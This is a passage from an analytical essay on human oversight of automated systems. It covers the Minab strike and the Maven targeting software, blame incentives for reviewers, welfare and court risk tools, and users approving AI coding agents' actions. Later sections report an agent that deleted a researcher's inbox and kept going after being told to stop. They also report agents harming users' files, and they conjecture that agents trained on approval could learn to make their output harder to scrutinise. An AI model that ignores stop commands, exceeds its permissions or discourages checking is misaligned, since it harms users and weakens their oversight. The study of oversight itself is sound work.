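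*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest press account, a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026 based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although builders had apparently finished walling the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmation. Some staff also expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is not clear why.

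Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that check for signs that a target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies.

CNN gave a different account in July. Its sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The two reports may concern different software. If they concern the same decision, they suggest nearly opposite failures. Staff who assumed that Maven would catch old records made the same kind of omission error as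 Skitka's students, by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. Officials who bypassed an alert ignored a correct warning to save time.

The inquiry has not publicly settled the matter. The military opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, received findings in April, but an official told reporters that the failures went back years and needed further examination (Egypt Independent). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to hold them back until after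 the November elections. The Pentagon still had not released them more than three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

AI's part in the strike therefore remains disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but that would be consistent with both press accounts, and also with a careful review that still failed.

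A longer review seems more likely to have changed the outcome here than in the other cases. According to Torpey, the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch, painted walls and playground markings. A few minutes could have been enough if the reviewer had looked outside the target file. More time on the file alone might not have helped, because it carried the old label. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

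Maven is much harder to blame for the shortage of time. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Fast software made it easier to plan so many strikes at once, but people chose the number of strikes and reviewers. Overload can also happen without AI. O'Connor points out that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel when a ship with essentially no AI shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

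### More reviewers or fewer cases

If an organisation sets its reviewers' workload, it can also reduce it. Spending five minutes on each of 2,400 cases a day takes 25 reviewers instead of one. At $60 an hour, they cost $12,000 a day instead of $480. Whether that is too much depends on the decisions being reviewed. A thousand one-hour reviews before the strikes on Iran would have taken 25 people one working week. The Pentagon's figures imply that it once had nearly 200 people working on civilian harm, who could have done those reviews in less than a day. They had other work, and some targets would have needed much more than an hour, but the cost would have been small for a country preparing a war.

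When decisions already cost little to make, reviewing each one fully can remove the reason to automate. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to decide a case alone and five to review a machine's decision properly, automation with full review can make her at most four times as productive, even if the machine is instant. To get ten times the output from each clerk, an organisation has to cut the average review to two minutes, and to get a hundred times, 12 seconds. As machines get faster and cheaper, review becomes nearly the whole cost of a decision, so it is the obvious place to save money. The same limit applies to a programmer who spends all day reviewing AI agents' requests for permission.

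The early writers' premise about time is strongest on hiring, because it requires only that many organisations will prefer not to hire more reviewers, even if they could. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that this would be inefficient. A company that keeps its reviews short can charge less, so even a conscientious competitor may find it hard to keep its own reviews longer unless the law sets a minimum for everyone.

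Extra people are likely to help more if they divide the cases between them than if they work on the same ones. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", people's tendency to feel less responsible for a task they share, and suggests designing decision systems that need as few people as possible.

The alternative is to send reviewers fewer cases. Cigna could have kept paying for the nerve test, at about $2.4 million a year. The military could have struck fewer targets on the first day. Delay makes people and mobile weapons harder to hit, since they move once an attack has begun, but buildings stay where they are, and speed may help less than commanders expect. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of designated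 targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

An organisation can also review only the cases that seem risky and let the rest go through. With the figures from the start of the section, if the 96 cases the reviewer can check properly include 18 of the day's 24 errors, she will stop about 14 of them, compared with fewer than one if she picks cases at random. But nobody approves the other 2,304 cases, so the human is no longer in the loop for those, and the result depends on how the cases are sorted. The Minab site would probably have got past a filter for targets near known schools, because the database did not list a school there, but a filter for old records would have caught it.

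In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) proposes slowing the decision down instead. The article would judge human control by whether the person considered the decision deliberately, which nobody can do in a rush. A weapon's interface might, for example, block approval until the user had checked other sources to confirm that no civilians were near the target. At Minab, such a rule would have required somebody to check sources outside the file. It would also have reduced the number of strikes the same staff could approve in a day, so a commander who wanted 1,000 would have had a strong reason to waive it.

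A Patriot crew could not follow that rule. If an incoming missile leaves ten seconds, the crew cannot take an extra minute, and requiring deliberate approval would amount to switching the system off. Officers have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where to put the battery, which routes friendly aircraft will fly and whether the computer may fire unless somebody objects.

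## Why agreeing is safer than overriding

Like the doctor in Friedman and Kahn's story, a reviewer with plenty of time may approve a recommendation she thinks is wrong if disagreeing threatens her career more than agreeing does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised this problem in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011, printed in 2014) for AI systems that officials can override. An official's superiors will blame him personally if he overrides the system and the result is bad, but he can blame the AI for a bad decision he lets stand.

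Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the argument in one sentence of their paper, in a passage about who takes the blame when an AI system fails. Bureaucrats already used procedures to avoid blame, and they thought an expert system with no personal interest in the outcome could be "an even better refuge". They gave no evidence about how officials use overrides, but their argument implies a fairly definite prediction.

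### Who takes the blame

A reviewer can agree or override, and the system can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She agrees** | Nothing goes wrong, so nobody looks for a culprit. | Harm follows, but she can point to the system, its makers and the office that bought it. |
| **She overrides** | Harm follows, and the decision was hers alone. | She prevents the harm, and usually nobody notices. |

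Let *O* be the blame she expects for a failed override, *A* the blame for a failed agreement, and *p* the chance, in her own judgement, that the system is wrong. Overriding is the safer choice for her only when

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *A*)

Suppose a failed override would hurt a reviewer nine times as much as a failed agreement. To protect herself, she should override only if she is more than 90 percent sure that the system is wrong. If both mistakes do the same harm to the public, the public would want her to override whenever she is more than 50 percent sure. If she has good reason to be 80 percent sure, she will still approve the system's decision, against the public's interest.

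The system's good record probably raises *O*. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an unreliable program can defend herself fairly easily, but she looks reckless if she wrongly overrules one that has been right 999 times in 1,000. As the system improves, there are fewer errors for her to find, and acting on her suspicions becomes riskier for her.

This assumes that her superiors will accept the AI as an excuse. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes an older arrangement that suggests why they might. Under what political scientists call the "public service bargain", civil servants accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An official can cite an AI's output in much the same way as a rule or a precedent.

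But Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI must have this effect. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat the machine as the one who acted. In their view, these arrangements result from choices about how to build the system and organise the office around it, and an agency could choose differently. If they are right, *O* and *A* depend largely on the institution, and the size of the problem should vary a lot between offices.

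### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

Apart from any blame from other people, the "moral buffer" that Cummings described can make a reviewer feel less responsible. In her version of the intensive-care example, a doctor can think that the computer, not he, decided to turn off the life support. She suggests that people can treat the computer as another member of the team and shift some of the responsibility to it.

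Her evidence is mostly indirect. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which subjects believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, compared with 35 percent when the person was out of sight. This shows that distance from a victim matters, but the subjects were obeying a man in the room and had no machine to advise them. She also cites a more relevant interview study, which found that computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. However, it involved only 29 students, all men, and did not test whether this view made them more likely to approve a computer's recommendations.

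A different problem arises when other people hold the human responsible for what the machine did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can protect the technology in a similar way, by taking the moral and legal blame for failures they had little control over.

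One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the other readings suggested that too much water was flowing. The operators shut off backup pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they had misleading information in the control room and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

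The operators had wrongly overridden an automatic safety system, which is the outcome Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected officials to fear. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened. But leaving the machine alone did not protect the safety driver of the Uber car in Tempe, whom Elish also discusses. She faced possible criminal charges because she had not intervened.

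A moral buffer makes approving easier, because the reviewer feels that somebody else has decided. But a moral crumple zone should make her more careful if she sees it coming, because agreeing no longer protects her. This partly undermines Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that agreeing with the computer will excuse her. The same reviewer can still experience both, if she signs because the computer seems to have made the decision and then loses her job for signing.

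An organisation can benefit when the person overseeing an algorithm takes the blame for its mistakes. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause. An agency that can blame a clerk has less reason to ask whether she was ever in a position to reject the algorithm's recommendation.

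### One profile in 170

The Polish job centres gave their staff good reasons to agree. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry document in which counsellors had changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, or about 1 in 170. HIIG's figure is much higher, at just under 4 percent, possibly because it covers a different period. About half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed at least one profile. If these counsellors handled average caseloads, they changed only about 1 profile in 85.

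A counsellor could accept the program's profile with no further work, but changing it meant taking the time to type a justification. The software logged each change, and the ministry could review it. Counsellors saw a warning, highlighted in green, to remember "that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

Counsellors were much less likely to get into trouble for agreeing with a wrong profile, because jobseekers had no right to appeal against it. Jobseekers suffered most of the harm from these mistakes. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most of the job centres' programmes.

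These rules create something close to the incentive Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, but the figures don't show whether counsellors were avoiding scrutiny or paperwork. A counsellor who didn't fear the ministry might still accept a doubtful profile to avoid writing a justification, especially if she had only a few minutes for each interview, or because her manager discouraged changes.

Many of the staff thought the program useless, so excessive trust in it is a poor explanation for their reluctance to overrule it. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They found that policy and the organisation of the job centres contributed. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds the staff's professionalism and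 the technology itself as factors, and notes that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition. Training about automation bias would have done little for a counsellor who already thought the program was wrong.

Counsellors could still steer the result through the answers they entered. One question was why the jobseeker had difficulty finding work, and none of the 22 possible answers was homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if employers objected to the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their automatic score. Counsellors did not have to justify their choice of answers in writing.

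This hidden discretion did not always lead to a better result for the jobseeker than the program would have given. It also requires the reviewer to control what goes into the system. When an AI gathers its own information, the person reviewing its proposals has no answers to adjust, so she must either object openly or approve them.

### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, openly departed from a risk-scoring tool's advice, and did so more often when it was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline, whose staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced the tool, which used its administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was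 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

The county later discovered a fault that had fed wrong values into the tool, including zeros where records existed, so some workers had seen wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones. Workers' decisions had changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required the supervisor's approval.

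This is good evidence against the view that officials will approve whatever the machine recommends, because the workers were doing their real jobs and nobody had planted the errors. It is weaker evidence that officials would stop a dangerous error, since most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The recalculated score, though better, was also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it may still have been right about the child.

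Several differences from Poland could explain the result. Hotline workers had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could look at the underlying records. The county did not expect them to follow the score in every case, because they had to consider more than risk. Failing to investigate could also leave a child in danger, so a worker could not assume that agreeing with a low score was safe.

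Needing a supervisor's approval made overriding more trouble, but it may also have made workers more willing to do it, because a worker who obtained approval no longer bore the blame alone if the decision went wrong. A Polish counsellor, by contrast, had to justify herself to the ministry afterwards, and the log recorded the change as hers. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that requiring permission to override need not produce rubber-stamping if supervisors are willing to give it.

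### Judges and risk scores

Judges provide further evidence that people with formal authority do not always follow a tool's recommendation. Many American courts use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing if released before trial. Reformers expected these tools to sharply and lastingly reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller reduction than expected. Researchers attribute this largely to wide differences in how far judges followed the recommendations, which a single override rate for all courts would hide.

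When the tool recommends release, a judge's career incentives may favor overriding it rather than following its score to avoid blame. If she releases a defendant on the tool's advice and he kills someone, voters are unlikely to blame the tool. If she keeps him in jail, nobody can see whether he would have behaved well, so she is unlikely to be blamed for a mistake.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument seems to need an amendment. Officials who fear blame will favour whichever option exposes them to less of it, which is often, but not always, the one the machine recommends. The amended argument fits both the Polish counsellors' behaviour and the disappointing effect on jail numbers.

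This explanation fits less well with a study of sentencing in Maryland that De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe, in which human errors had made some recommended sentences too short or too long. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. A judge whose only fear was looking soft on crime would have done the opposite. Perhaps a lenient recommendation protected judges who already wanted to be lenient from blame, or perhaps these judges were thinking more about the cases than about their careers.

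Overriding can also do harm. In one of the bail studies, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in incarceration. These judges had effective authority and used it, but it would be odd to count their overrides as successful oversight.

### Do officials defer to algorithms as such?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automatic deference in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022. They gave participants a prediction that other information called into question, and told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from a human expert. The participants in the third experiment were 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

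These results count against the idea that officials give a machine special authority. They do not show that officials resist bad advice, because the comparison was with human advice, which people may also follow too readily. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The participants also did not risk their jobs by disagreeing. Officials who follow any recommendation their office backs, whether it comes from a computer or a consultant, would behave as Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared without preferring algorithms.

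In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found what they call selective adherence. People were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because of the scandal. Where it occurs, a reviewer may override often enough to look independent and still let through errors that match her prejudices.

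### When accountability helps

Even if fear of blame can make people approve too much, experimental evidence suggests that reviewers should not be held less accountable. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, people using a flight simulator had to justify their strategies and results. Cummings writes that this reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall performance. Accountability had this effect when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

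The effect was less clear among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, an employer could not produce the same behaviour by telling pilots they are accountable.

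There is little other evidence to settle the matter. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins observes that most research on accountability is about people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little is about people working with automation.

The simulator result and the Polish figures are compatible, because the two groups were accountable for different things. Skitka's participants were accountable for accuracy, so a wrong agreement counted against them as much as any other mistake. The ministry asked counsellors to explain a decision only when they disagreed with the program. In the formula above, accountability for accuracy makes *O* and *A* equal, and the reviewer should override whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If only failed overrides count, *A* is zero and she should never override, however sure she is that the system is wrong.

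One-sided accountability also removes her reason to check for errors, since she would sign whatever she found. This can be true even if she would get some blame for approving an error. At the nine-to-one ratio, she needs to be more than 90 percent sure of an error before overriding is worth the risk, so a check that leaves her 80 percent sure doesn't change her decision. She would look complacent to an observer, although she might be as skilled and attentive as before.

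The opposite imbalance also causes trouble. If her superiors punish every error she lets through but no unnecessary refusals, *O* is zero and she should reject anything she doubts even slightly. A hospital whose doctors overrode every drug recommendation for this reason would lose the benefit of a good system. Its managers would probably then make overrides harder, which could bring back the first problem.

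Judging reviewers by their process avoids some of these difficulties. A reviewer who has examined the right evidence and recorded her reasons can defend either decision, even if it turns out badly. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability was most likely to encourage careful thought when people knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience, when that audience cared about accuracy and about how they reached their decision, and when they did not know which answer it preferred.

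A Polish counsellor could guess which answer the ministry preferred, since the software warned her only when she changed a profile. The written justification she gave for a change was a kind of process accountability, but it covered fewer than 1 percent of decisions. To balance it with scrutiny of agreement, somebody would also have had to examine a sample of the roughly 170 profiles that counsellors accepted for each one they changed. A right of appeal would have provided some of this checking, because jobseekers had a strong interest in finding mistakes.

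## How users approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write software meet most of the conditions in the early writers' argument. They work quickly, ask for permission often, and are usually right. Their users' behavior is therefore the closest available test of whether approval turns into a formality, and the companies that make the agents can measure that behavior across millions of sessions.

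Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used agents. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on her computer until it finishes or asks a question. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code took about ten actions per user instruction on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

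### From one prompt to a standing permission

An agent shows a permission prompt when it proposes an action that its settings do not already allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which Claude Code asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Codex asks less often. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change, and starts with no network access. It asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. Both agents wait for the user's answer, so the user is in the loop.

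The user can refuse the action or allow it once. In Codex, she can also allow that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. She can also write a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking, or switch the prompts off altogether. The last three options take her out of the loop for some actions, which she can at best monitor and interrupt.

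A standing rule can allow much more than it seems to. A developer who is tired of approving small Python programs may tell the agent never to ask about commands that begin with "python". But such a command can run any Python program, including one the agent has just written to delete her files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. It treats many of the rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything.

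Users who do read the prompts may not learn much from them. Most prompts in working products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. That paper examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve its own actions, in 31 the prompt gave too little information, and some reports involved both. Because the reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, they cannot show how often approval fails.

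### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97 percent. The rise could reflect declining attention, but the agent's proposals may also have improved, and the two figures may cover different users.

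Even careful users might approve nearly all requests. OpenAI had a second AI agent judge the requests that Codex would otherwise have sent to a person, and it approved about 99 percent of them. If that is roughly the right share, Claude Code users who refuse 3 percent of requests are not obviously refusing too few, although the two products require approval for different actions.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is good evidence that people read the plans, but weaker evidence that they don't read the prompts, because a plan offers more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, but she is unlikely to care how the agent lists the files in a folder.

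Stronger evidence comes from planted errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks with the agent. In each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Early writers expected this kind of decline. Some of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly get there sooner. Even if fatigue caused the whole difference, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 late in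 one.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm them. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. The figure still has some value, but developers protecting their own work might do better.

People with no software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60 percent of the unwanted ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. Half of the approvals that the experiment counted as mistakes would be hard to call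 careless, or even wrong, in ordinary life. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

About a third of the group also let it add $12 of travel insurance, and about a third let it buy the $25 lounge pass. These three actions account for 53 of the 96 unwanted ones that the group approved, and some participants may have wanted them.

Yan's participants had advantages that Claude Code users lack. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. People are less likely to miss what they're looking for when it is common, so the 60 percent is probably close to the best people can do when approving actions one at a time.

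Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They let through 60 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40 percent for people who decided on each action individually. The reason is unclear, but setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

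### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that inattention is common but far from universal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Such selective checking can be sensible if users can tell which requests are dangerous.

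Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference well within chance. Reading the code afterwards cannot make up for this, because a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

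Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to be less careful in reviewing the requests that still reached them.

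Records of code review fit the prediction less well. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can examine before somebody adds them to a project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agents' pull requests that were added without review fell steadily over the period it studied. If familiarity made reviewers less careful, that share should have risen. Even so, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84 percent of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though people may read a change without leaving a comment.

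Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that accept some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds don't look like rubber-stamping, whether they reflect more care or just more mistakes to fix.

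Differences between pull requests and permission prompts may explain this. A pull request's reviewer sees exactly what will change, she isn't waiting for the agent to finish her own task, and her project will have to maintain the code for years.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may be replacing action-by-action approval with monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one human input and the next), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and that the pattern indicates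 "some form of active monitoring".

Following an agent's progress could well be better oversight than approving each of its commands. Developers who do so can stop the agent and explain when it has misunderstood the task, which they might never notice while approving forty small commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports from interviews with 17 experienced developers that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, so approval prompts are only one part of their oversight.

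However, the interruption figures are weak evidence for it. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, while one who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3 percent of prompts. She refuses something in about 9 percent of turns and interrupts in another 5 percent. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts in 9 percent of turns would step in less often overall. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, although the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

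People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and people who reach 750 sessions may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

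Even a user who watches an agent closely can be too late to stop it, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then saw it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop. Noticing a mistake a minute later is usually good enough if a developer can undo it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its API are irreversible, but a human has to check those before they run.

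Supervisors who actively check the work can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the study of 36 people described earlier, participants sometimes misread the evidence they had produced, and their confidence stayed about the same from task to task even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. They would still have looked diligent in a log of the tests they ran.

Data from outside Anthropic do not settle the question. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that in 83 percent of the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns, the human was active at most 30 percent of the time. But a user silently watching the screen would probably count as inactive, and the data cannot distinguish an interruption from a user adding information.

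An experiment could settle whether users stop more harmful actions by approving each action or by watching and interrupting. Researchers would randomly assign experienced users to one method or the other, plant harmful actions in their ordinary work, and count how many each group stopped before the damage was done. Repeating this with the same people over several months would show whether either method decays. Anthropic planted harmful actions in its study of testers, but only for people approving prompts, and only within one session.

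### Whether careless approvals could train worse agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow its plan, reasoning and choice of tools while trying to do her own work, and she benefits if the work goes ahead. They expect her attention to fail first, then her skills. There is fairly good evidence, including the testers' results, that users approve actions out of fatigue. The evidence for lasting damage to skills comes mostly from other kinds of work, and nobody has yet followed the overseers of agents for years to see whether it happens to them.

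They also suggest that bad oversight could lead to worse oversight through training, even if no developer intends it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If they treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts anything fluent will reward fluency. The next version of the agent may then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, which would lead users to check even less.

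A small calculation shows how it could work. Let *e* be the share of an agent's proposals that are flawed and *d* the share of flaws its user catches. If she approves everything else, her approval rate is

1 − *e* × *d*

Suppose one agent writes clear plans, 10 percent of which are flawed, and the user spots and rejects half of the flawed ones. She approves 95 percent of its plans. A second agent's plans are flawed 20 percent of the time, but they read so smoothly that she spots only a tenth of the flawed ones and approves 98 percent of its plans. Training that rewards approval would favour the second agent, although she approves 18 flawed plans in every 100 from it, compared with five from the first.

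Rewarding an agent for user approval teaches it to discourage scrutiny only if users still check its actions but can be put off checking. Suppose a user works with two agents, one with flaws in 10 percent of its actions and the other in 20 percent, and catches only 1 flaw in 100 with either. She approves 99.9 percent of the first agent's actions and 99.8 percent of the second's, so the two agents earn nearly the same reward. Completely careless approval would therefore teach an agent very little, including about how to discourage scrutiny.

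Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this argument with research showing that users prefer models that flatter them, and with the work on concealed failures mentioned earlier. The loop itself is a conjecture, which they call "potential." They do not show that any company rewards its agents for approved permission prompts, or that agents' explanations have become harder to check as a result. Developers can also train coding agents on whether the code passes its tests, and a tired user cannot distort those results. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

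### Autonomy as a setting

The early writers' prediction was wrong in one respect, because people handed power to the machines openly. The makers of coding agents measured approval fatigue, published the results and offered users a way to stop approving actions. Claude Code already had an option to skip all permissions, with the word "dangerously" in its name, and Codex had a "Full Access" mode. In 2026 the makers of both products added a middle option, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's requests.

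OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the system as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on the agent stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the swap with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

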